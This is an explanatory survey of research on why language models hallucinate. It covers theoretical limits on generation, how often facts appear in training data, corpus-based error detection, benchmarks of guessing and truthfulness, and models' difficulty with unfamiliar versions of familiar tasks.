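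The "lim inf" is the lowest level the share keeps returning to in the long run. No generator can guarantee a lim inf above 1/2, because even if the generator is given the language, the opponent can always reveal the earliest unused string and so claim at least half of any opening stretch of the language's strings.

Kleinberg and Wei proved that a generator can always reach a density of at least 1/8 while eventually making no errors. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they report having since raised this to 1/2, the best possible. In the example with whole numbers, a generator can always stay above the lowest example it has seen and still cover many negative numbers, because the opponent must keep revealing lower ones and the generator can fill in the gaps between them.

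A model with a density of 1/2 might produce half of all valid statements but almost none about one subject. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the share produced within every large stretch of the ordering, and note that for some countable collections no eventually valid generator can guarantee a share above zero. When strings have several dimensions, as the numerical representations of text do, the best strategy for one possible language may do less well for another.

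### When errors never stop

Real language models keep making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow for this in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* by defining the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps on which the output is wrong. A generator can have a rate of zero and still make infinitely many errors. For example, a generator that errs only on steps numbered with perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps, or 0.1%, and the share keeps falling toward zero.

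A generator can eventually stop making errors on any countable collection, so the new results concern uncountable collections, which are too large to list. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some of these require infinitely many errors but allow an error rate of zero. For every error rate above zero, there is also a collection for which that rate is the lowest possible.

For some collections of languages, such as the collection of all infinite sets of numbers, the opponent can prevent the generator from ever being right. The opponent picks each new example from the numbers neither side has used, so the revealed numbers form a language that contains none of the generator's outputs. Arbitrary facts are similar, because the examples don't make any unseen statement a better guess than another.

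Panigrahi and colleagues show that tolerating more errors doesn't always let a generator cover more of the truth. They construct a collection for which a generator can eventually avoid all errors, but only by producing a vanishing share of the language. Allowing hallucinations, however many, doesn't increase that share. More generally, for any density up to 1/2 and any hallucination rate above zero, they find a collection where a generator can achieve both but can't improve on either, even by giving up on the other.

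The hallucination rate can also be misleading when a generator repeats itself. Suppose a generator outputs the same true statement on 90% of steps and a new false one on each remaining step. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but nearly all of its distinct statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study generators that may never repeat an output, and again find collections for every combination of density up to 1/2 and hallucination rate above zero.

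## Are models less accurate about facts they rarely saw in training?

The theorems so far separate facts in the training data from facts missing from it. Real models also fail to recall many facts that are in the data, especially rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models answer questions less accurately when the people, places or things in them appear rarely in the training data, and concluded that the relationship is causal. The "long tail" is the huge number of subjects that each come up only a few times. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues linked accuracy to the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page.

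### Counting how often a model saw a fact

Page visits only indirectly measure what a model was trained on, and searching the training data for a name can give the wrong count. "Buffalo" may mean a city or a football team, and an article may call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions of people, places and other things throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones. They then trained 12 small models on the text without the labels and, for each question in Mallen and colleagues' PopQA set, counted the training passages that mention both the subject and the answer. This count tracked accuracy better than page visits did, and better than counts of the subject or the answer alone.

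The models answered up to 66% of PopQA questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together in the training text, but only 7.4% overall, because most PopQA questions concern rare facts. SmolLM 1.7B, which had trained on far more text, got 73% of the questions about frequent pairs right and 14.9% overall.

How often a fact appears in training doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it. Gottesman and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each fact had appeared since the last test. The model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared 1 to 10 times, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. It learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. For the most frequent facts, correct answers were associated with a larger share of passages that referred to both things in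 the fact by name, such as "Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president".

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained four architectures at two sizes on the same Wikipedia text to see whether a model's design matters. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the design behind most current language models, while xLSTM and Mamba-2 process text in other ways. The researchers gave the models a multiple-choice test, turning each option into a sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and checking whether the model gave the true sentence the highest probability. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the training sentences that mention both its subject and its answer.

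| Architecture | Below 1,024 sentences: small / larger model | 1,024 or more: small / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% / 28.6% | 83.4% / 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% / 32.7% | 88.7% / 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% / 29.0% | 79.4% / 82.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 26.8% / 30.5% | 82.2% / 81.4% |

Changing the architecture moved accuracy by less than ten points, while every model did at least 50 points better on the frequent facts. Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results:

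accuracy(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of sentences that mention the fact, and α is higher for models that learn more from each mention. For the larger Llama model, α is 0.12, so the curve gives an accuracy of 12% with no mentions, 34% with 10 and 49% with 100. Each tenfold increase in mentions removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The curve gives only 62% at 1,000 mentions, well below the model's actual accuracy on the most frequent facts. Those facts make up only about 3% of the test, so they had little influence on the fit.

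The two experiments' results on model size seem to conflict. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on frequent facts but hardly better on rare ones, whereas Christoph and colleagues found the gains among the rarer facts. Much of this conflict may be due to different cutoffs for rarity. A fact with 500 mentions is frequent in the first experiment, where the cutoff is 100 passages, and rare in the second. The tests also differ. One had models pick the answer from a list, which is easier than producing it and may reveal weak knowledge that the other test misses.

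All of these models are small, and frequency may matter less in larger ones trained on more text. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. Earlier work had found that models stick to the memorised answer more often when texts mention the country frequently. This held in 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Perhaps models trained on 36 trillion tokens memorise even the less common capitals securely. However, Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequencies from a general collection of text, which may not match Qwen3's training data. Their experiment also measures how firmly a model sticks to a fact rather than how accurately it recalls one, and capitals are well-known facts.

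### Rare facts and new claims

A rare fact is still in the training data, so a model that recalls it correctly is reproducing that data. This is true even of a monofact, a fact that appears only once in the data, although monofacts are used to estimate how many facts are missing.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about rare facts and gets 30 right, and answers 100 about frequent facts and gets 85 right. Suppose also that its training data contain every correct answer and none of the wrong ones. The model then makes 70 new claims about rare facts and 15 about frequent ones. In both groups, all the new claims are false and all the reproduced ones are true.

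Rarity raised the share of new claims, P(new), from 15% to 70%, but it did not change P(false | new) or P(false | reproduced), the two rates in the belief under test. The claims were also new because they were wrong, as with a misremembered birthday. The frequency experiments are therefore good evidence that models recall rare facts poorly, but they can't show that departing from the training data makes a model less accurate. In real data, some wrong answers would also be in the corpus.

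### Using the corpus to catch errors

If a model's errors often connect things that its training data never connect, a program could look for such connections and correct them. *QuCo-RAG* does this as part of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieving documents for every sentence is slow and can distract the model, so the program has to decide when to search. Most earlier methods search when the model's own probabilities suggest uncertainty. QuCo-RAG instead consults the four trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2, through the Infini-gram search engine:

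1. Before the model answers, the program picks out the names in the question and counts how often each occurs in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia with the question and adds the top three passages to the prompt.
2. The model writes one sentence. A second, much smaller model breaks it into claims, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object.
3. For each claim, the program counts the corpus passages of about 1,000 tokens that contain both the subject and the object.
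4. If the count for any claim is zero, the program searches Wikipedia for the subject and the relation, leaving out the suspect object, and the model rewrites the sentence.
5. The model writes the next sentence, and the checks repeat until the answer is complete.

One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare in the corpus, so the program searches at the start, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then names his mother as Anna Żuławski. The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the program searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrects the answer to Małgorzata Braunek. A competing method that relied on the model's probabilities accepted a wrong director because the model gave him a high probability.

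The researchers tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of two sets that require combining several facts. On one set, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model got 28.5% of answers exactly right without retrieval, 41.7% with the method, and 29.7% with the best of six other retrieval methods. Across three model sizes and both question sets, the method beat the best alternative by 5.3 to 12.0 percentage points. With GPT-5-chat, it beat the best alternative by 8.7 and 5.5 points, even though the researchers had to use the OLMo-2 corpus in place of OpenAI's secret training data.

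Results for the smallest OLMo-2 model on one question set show where the gains came from:

| Average corpus count of the names in the question | No retrieval | DRAGIN, which uses the model's uncertainty | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8% | 12.2% | 22.8% |
| 1–10 | 11.1% | 13.7% | 28.2% |
| 501–1,000 | 29.6% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Over 5,000 | 25.9% | 29.6% | 42.6% |

DRAGIN, which uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to retrieve documents, barely helped on questions with the rarest names. This suggests that uncertainty was a poor indicator of errors on those questions. Without retrieval, accuracy stopped rising once the names were fairly common. A question can mention only famous names and still depend on an obscure connection between them.

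### Familiar names, wrong relation

The check misses false claims whose subject and object do appear together, such as "Rome is the capital of France". To find out how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-5.2 identify the false sentences in 200 wrong answers from each question set.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Flagged by the co-occurrence check | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
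| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Missed because the relation was wrong | 60 (68% of misses) | 63 (59% of misses) |

In most of the missed cases, the model linked two things that occur together in its training data but stated the wrong relation between them. The sample contains only answers that were still wrong at the end, so we can't tell from it what share of all false sentences the method catches. But it shows that familiar names don't reliably prevent errors.

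The program searches only for the two names because documents word the same relation in different ways, such as "employed by" and "worked at." The researchers also tried searching for the whole claim as a phrase, which raised the share of false sentences flagged to 81% and 77%. Final accuracy rose by 2.1 to 2.4 points, but the program made 39% to 51% more searches. Many true claims never appear in exactly the model's words, so this stricter check can flag a true sentence because its wording is new.

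### Familiar wording as a warning sign

If the names in a claim help predict its accuracy, the wording of the question might too. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), using two RedPajama models whose 1.3-trillion-token training corpus is public. They counted how often runs of one to five tokens from each question and answer occur in the corpus, then checked whether higher counts went with correct answers. They classed an answer as a hallucination if it did not match a reference answer.

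They measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct answers have familiarity scores of 9 and 4, and two wrong ones have scores of 6 and 2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (9 against 6, 9 against 2, and 4 against 2), so AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

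For general-knowledge questions, the familiarity of the question predicted accuracy with an AUROC of about 0.6, so in about four out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer was to the more familiar question. Familiarity had no measurable relation to accuracy when the answers came from a passage in the prompt. The model's own probability for its answer was a better predictor, although adding the corpus counts sometimes improved the prediction.

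This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large effect of fact frequency. A question about an obscure composer may use the same common phrases as one about Mozart, so its average score is a poor measure of how often the answer appeared in training. Many ordinary questions also contain new wording. In one question set, 44% of five-token runs were missing from the corpus.

For answers, accuracy rose with frequency in the corpus only up to a point, and very common answers were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorised patterns and templates. For instance, when asked when the Tower of London was finished, one model output only "Q:", the marker that introduces questions in its prompt. This is a very common string but not a false claim, so at least some of the apparent errors among very frequent answers are formatting failures.

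### Not knowing and guessing

A model that can't recall a fact doesn't have to state a falsehood, since it can decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measure how often models guess instead. Their original test has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers, in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test's "hallucination rate" is

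hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

where i, p and a are the numbers of incorrect, partially correct and unattempted answers. Correct answers don't enter the formula, so this is not the share of a model's answers that are false. It is the share of questions on which the model answered incorrectly, out of all those it did not get fully right. An incorrect answer counts whether or not it appears in the training data.

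Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One answers 2 of the rest incorrectly and declines 38, so its hallucination rate is 2/40, or 5%. The other answers 24 incorrectly and declines 16, for a rate of 60%. Their accuracy is the same, but the second makes 12 times as many false statements. Similarly, in the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Grok 4 to about 39%.

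The differences among leading models have since grown. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier questions that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

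A model with a higher hallucination rate can still know more. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and Artificial Analysis gives 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus knew more of the answers but made over three times as many errors. In September, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, and one that declined them all would have no errors and no correct answers.

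Models can also guess less without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. Since ordinary scoring rewards guessing, a high hallucination rate may partly reflect how a company trained its model.

AA-Omniscience doesn't sort its questions by how often the answers appear in training data, so it can't show whether models guess more about rarer facts. The multiple-choice test that Christoph and colleagues used does distinguish rarer facts, but it ranks the options and leaves models no way to abstain. The models' accuracy of about 30% on rarer facts therefore reflects what they failed to learn. The number of false statements they would make also depends on how often they answer when they don't know.

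## When does reproducing the training data cause errors?

Unlike the training data in Kalai and Vempala's theorems, real training data contain falsehoods, and models can repeat them. Models can also make errors by following common phrases and associations too closely, even when every training document is correct.

### Repeated misconceptions

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability under the distribution of the training data. They contrast this with a failure to learn. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned to multiply reliably. Better learning should make such mistakes rarer but imitative falsehoods more common.

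To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest version predicted seven years of bad luck. Across all the questions, larger versions gave fewer true answers:

| GPT-3 version (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
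|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

The decline is much smaller in the last column, which is calculated from the others. The smallest model scored well on truth largely because many of its answers were irrelevant or empty, and such answers count as true if they assert nothing false. Among informative answers, those from the smallest and largest models were true about equally often.

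Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which gave them no way to avoid the question, so evasion can't be the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest model consistently got right, which could have made the test unfair to it. But on the 380 questions they didn't filter in this way, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest.

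Two checks support the idea that the models were imitating people. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in questions about misconceptions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference, so odd phrasing was probably not the problem. However, the researchers didn't search the training data for the false answers. The data plausibly contain the superstition about mirrors, but seem less likely to contain another model's answer that "Abbey Road" is illegal in the United States, which that model may have invented.

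The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the test's creators in early 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even models that have only been pretrained seem to improve with size. It describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as probably close to human performance. It attributes part of the improvement to later training that targets truthfulness, since chat models score well above base models of similar ability. But in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an instruction-tuned model scored 61.1% on the combined measure of truth and informativeness, compared with 87% for the human participant in the original experiment.

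High scores on TruthfulQA are also hard to interpret. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. The test's creators introduced a version with only two options, but *Judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, such as an answer's length and number of negations, help identify the true option there too. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) adds that public test questions inevitably enter training data. A model that memorised the reference answers would be right because it reproduces its training data, but it might still repeat misconceptions that the test leaves out.

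### Tracing errors to the corpus

Ravichander and colleagues did search training corpora for models' errors. They sorted the errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the data contained a false statement, or one that became false when the model took it out of context.
- **Type C:** the data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one.

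An error can belong to both of the first two types. For instance, a corpus may contain news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya.

The clearest apparent cases of Type B involved software. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to solve programming problems in Python and checked whether the packages imported by the code were listed in the Python Package Index, the main public list. They then searched a corpus for the names that were missing. Of the 29 distinct names that Llama-3-70B seemed to have invented, 21 (72%) appeared in C4, a public collection of web text. But C4 was only a stand-in for Llama's undisclosed training data. For OLMo, the only one of the eight models with public training data, the figure was 28 of 73 (38%).

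A name can appear in the corpus without a false claim being made about it. When Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents, they found names of modules inside somebody's own project, functions within other packages, deprecated packages and parts of programs in other languages. Some of the names, such as "my_class", look like placeholders from tutorials.

Other names belonged to real packages that the index lists under a different name. Programmers install "djangorestframework", for example, but import it as "rest_framework", one of the supposed hallucinations of two Llama models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) corrects similar mistakes in an earlier version of its data. Of 121 Python package names that five models all seemed to invent, 26 came only from correct import statements. The 72% is therefore an upper limit on the share of Llama's names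 for which Ravichander and colleagues found a false or misleading source in C4, and the true share may be much lower.

Churilov's corrected results still suggest a common source for some errors. He tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were of packages that did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names. These made up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names.

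Churilov proposes two explanations. The models may have learned from the same public tutorials, which sometimes call a package by an informal name, or they may have extended a naming convention too far. For example, "@ember/service" looks like the name of an installable JavaScript package, but it exists only inside the main Ember package. Only under the first explanation would the models be reproducing a mistake from their training data rather than making a new false claim. Churilov didn't search that data, so he can't tell from his results which explanation is correct.

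Ravichander and colleagues found that errors on some other tasks had little basis in the corpus. They asked models to describe famous meetings between people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. They took three models that often did so and examined 100 invented meetings from each. The two people's names rarely appeared together in any document, so the models were probably not repeating existing stories.

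They also examined facts that OLMo had added to summaries of news articles. For each fact they could check, they read ten relevant training documents and found no support, though ten is a small sample. Among the more accurate models, 83% of summary errors came from misreading the article in the prompt and 17% from adding something to it. The errors about senators' colleges, described earlier, were often of Type A.

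### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that occur even when all the training data are correct. According to the paper, a model ignores the part of a question that makes it unusual and gives the answer that fits the more common version. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician.

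One training set gives made-up locations for made-up events. Five examples have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth, about the company Majorette moving its headquarters, has the answer "Istanbul". All six begin with the same question about where the event took place. Models trained on such data tend to answer "Dubai" for the Majorette event as well.

Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative hallucination rate, R, which is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer questions, divided by how often it gives that answer to the questions where it is correct. If a model answers "Dubai" to 36% of the Istanbul questions and 90% of the Dubai questions, R = 0.36/0.90 = 0.4.

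They find that R depends on three quantities. The first is relative popularity, P, the number of common examples divided by the number of rarer ones, which is 5 in the Dubai case. The second is relative length, L, the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words and only "singer" distinguishes it, so L = 7. The third is the size of the model, S. For popularity, the law is

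R = α log(P/P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants estimated from experiments. The laws for length and model size have the same form with different constants.

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 0.2 when P = 5 and 0.4 when P = 25. Each fivefold increase in P then adds 0.2 to R, so R is about 0.57 when P = 100. Doubling P adds about 0.09, whether from 5 common examples per rare one to 10 or from 50 to 100. The law can't hold for arbitrarily large P, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

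Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, varying one quantity at a time: P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each quantity. The curves also predicted the rates for models trained further on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8%, or about four percentage points when the actual rate was 50%. The result for model size is less certain than the other two because the largest models belonged to different families from the smaller ones.

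Their proposed remedy gives some evidence about the mechanism. A program deletes a word that the model may be ignoring and checks how much the probability of each answer changes. It scores an answer y as

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word)

When asked for a famous African machine learning researcher, one Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 0.3 with or without the word "African" in the question, while an African researcher has a probability of 0.05 with the word and 0.005 without it. One method scores each answer by the natural log of the ratio of these two probabilities and chooses the answer with the highest score. Bengio scores 0 and the African researcher scores log 10, or about 2.3, so the method chooses the African researcher. On questions about when made-up events happened, this method raised a Llama 2 model's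 accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0%, so the model must have stored many of the rarer facts that it had failed to state.

### Memorised steps in a chain of reasoning

A common pattern in the training data can also cause an error in a single step of a longer solution. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for such errors in the output of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which they chose because they could search its training data. They asked it to reason step by step through maths word problems, formulas, lists of fruit to count and book titles to capitalise.

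Each task had a familiar and an unfamiliar version. In the unfamiliar versions, the maths problems used larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, the lists were longer or named rarer fruit, and the titles needed a capital only on the last word. For each version of each task, the researchers took 200 wrong solutions and 200 correct ones. In the wrong solutions, one model found the first faulty step and another, GPT-4o, marked the wrong tokens in it.

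They then scored how closely the model's choice at each token followed the frequencies in its training data:

1. They took the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities at that point.
2. For the "local" score, they counted how often each of the 20 followed the immediately preceding words in the training data.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the probabilities and the counts. It is 1 if the more frequent continuation always has the higher probability.
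4. They calculated two similar scores from how often each candidate occurs alongside influential words in the question ("long-range") or in the answer so far ("mid-range").

In one example, the model had to count how often the word "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It answered incorrectly that the word was "appearing 5" times. The local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03, which suggests that the model followed a common phrase instead of the list.

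| Task | Accuracy: familiar / unfamiliar | Wrong tokens whose highest score was local: familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 82.0% / 25.6% | 67.3% / 47.4% |
| Formulas | 89.8% / 39.3% | 51.7% / 44.3% |
| Counting | 43.1% / 19.2% | 52.0% / 66.3% |
| Capitalisation | 26.7% / 53.1% | 64.7% / 64.9% |

Li and colleagues describe local memorisation as leading to up to 67% of wrong tokens, but the figure doesn't show that memorisation caused that many errors, because one of the three scores has to be the highest for every token, even if all three are low. The better evidence is that high scores help to locate mistakes. In faulty steps from the word problems, the token with the highest score of any kind was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token. Across all four tasks, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%.

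Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect steps on familiar problems, but lower scores on unfamiliar problems. Following frequent patterns may therefore help when a problem resembles the training data and cause errors when it doesn't. These are correlations, however, and the study didn't test whether removing the common phrases from the training data would eliminate the errors.

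### Old words, new claims

Whether these errors are evidence against the belief depends on what the model reproduced. The phrase "appearing 5" is old, but the claim that "pitanga" appears five times in this list is almost certainly new.

| Error | What the training data contain | Is the false claim new? |
|---|---|---|
| Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | Presumably the superstition itself | No |
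| Importing a package that no longer exists | Code from when it existed | No, but the claim is out of date |
| Installing a module from somebody's private project | The name, in code where it works | Usually yes |
| The Majorette event took place in Dubai | Other events in Dubai, and the correct answer | Yes |
| "Pitanga" appears five times in this list | The phrase "appearing 5" | Almost certainly yes |

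The last three errors support the belief at the level of claims, because the model made false statements that its data did not contain. But they are a problem for a common explanation of the belief, that models go wrong when they depart from familiar material. In the Dubai and "pitanga" cases, the model seems to have gone wrong because it stayed too close to that material. Pushing its outputs closer to common training text might make these errors more frequent.

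Errors that draw on fiction are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 generated the claim that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. If the training data state the laws only as part of a story, the claim that real machines obey them is new, but the model may have reproduced a falsehood if someone seriously made that claim online.

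The real counterexamples are false claims reproduced from the training data, such as misconceptions, outdated statements and authors' mistakes. They belong in the "reproduced and false" cell of the earlier table. They show that P(false | reproduced) is above zero, but the belief is only that this rate is lower than P(false | new). Lin and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, so their results can't show how often reproduced claims are false in general. For such questions, the inequality could even reverse if a model's reproduced answers were mostly myths and its new ones mostly sound inferences. To find out, researchers would have to search the training data for the true answers as well as the false ones, since a model that correctly rejects a myth may also be repeating its training data.

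## Do models make more mistakes on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks?

In the "Dubai" and "pitanga" examples, models seemed to follow common patterns when the question required something else. If this weakness is general, models should make more mistakes when a familiar task has an unfamiliar rule. Researchers test this with counterfactual tasks, which keep the reasoning of a familiar task but change one of its conventions.

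These tests concern task novelty, not claim novelty, and they avoid the selection effect described earlier because the researchers sort questions, not answers.

### Changing one convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four models on unfamiliar versions of 11 familiar tasks. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of conditions that apply. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. Nearly all texts use base 10, where each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, and the only digits are 0 to 8.

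To add 47 and 35 in base 9:

1. Add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get eight. Write 8.

The answer is 83, whereas in base 10 it would be 82. A model that has only learned base-10 sums will probably apply the base-10 rule here and make the new, false claim that the answer is 82.

A model might also fail because it doesn't know what "base 9" means, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to each task as a comprehension check. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. The number after 48 is 50 in base 9, but 49 in base 10. A model that passes this check and still gets the sums wrong understands base 9 but can't add correctly in it.

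Some of the other tasks were:

| Task | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0 | "ThonPy", which numbers them from 1 |
| Chess openings | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swap places |
| Guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned |
| Drawing with code | An upright object | The same object rotated or upside down |
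| Logic | Premises that mostly fit common sense | Premises that contradict it |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 almost always did worse on the changed versions. Their accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks. Showing it up to 16 solved examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

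But the models usually did better than chance on the changed tasks, and models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the changed version too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combined some general reasoning with behavior tied to the usual conditions. All four models are now obsolete, so the size of these gaps is only of historical interest.

### Common tasks and likely answers

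In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such gaps from how language models learn. A model trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common there than on rarer versions of them, even when the rarer versions are no more complex. It should also do better when the correct answer is likely text.

Shift ciphers allow a clean test of the first prediction. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding works the same way for all 25 shifts. Most shift ciphers in internet text use a shift of 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) or 13 (a convention on message boards). GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half correctly with a shift of 13, and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts.

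Smaller differences in frequency mattered too. Versions of Pig Latin, a children's code, differ in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found 68 descriptions of the "-way" version in a large public corpus and only eight of the "-hay" version. Across the four versions they found in the corpus, GPT-4's accuracy at translating into Pig Latin rose with frequency, from 23% to 42%.

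To test the second prediction, the researchers changed the answer but not the task. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length, and shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A letter-by-letter method should decode both equally well, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was not.

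McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely it is as ordinary English. Suppose a model is uncertain how the cipher works, so that the correct answer fits only 20 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times likelier as English, it comes out five times as probable overall. If the model could apply the cipher perfectly, the wrong answer's fit would be zero, and its likelihood as English wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues claim only that this calculation describes the problem models have to solve, not that models carry it out.

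Mistakes of this kind can be very fluent. One coded sentence meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The experiment is good evidence that an unlikely correct answer makes errors more frequent. It is weaker evidence about factual errors, because the model only had to transform text, not recall anything about the world.

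### The same tests on a reasoning model

In 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it many of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). On the original sets of problems, o1 was about as accurate on rare versions of tasks as on common ones.

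This could mean that the frequency of a task no longer mattered, or that the problems had become too easy to reveal a difference. So the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, o1 did about as well on a shift of 12 as on a shift of 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but it did worse on the shift of 12 when the answer was less likely.

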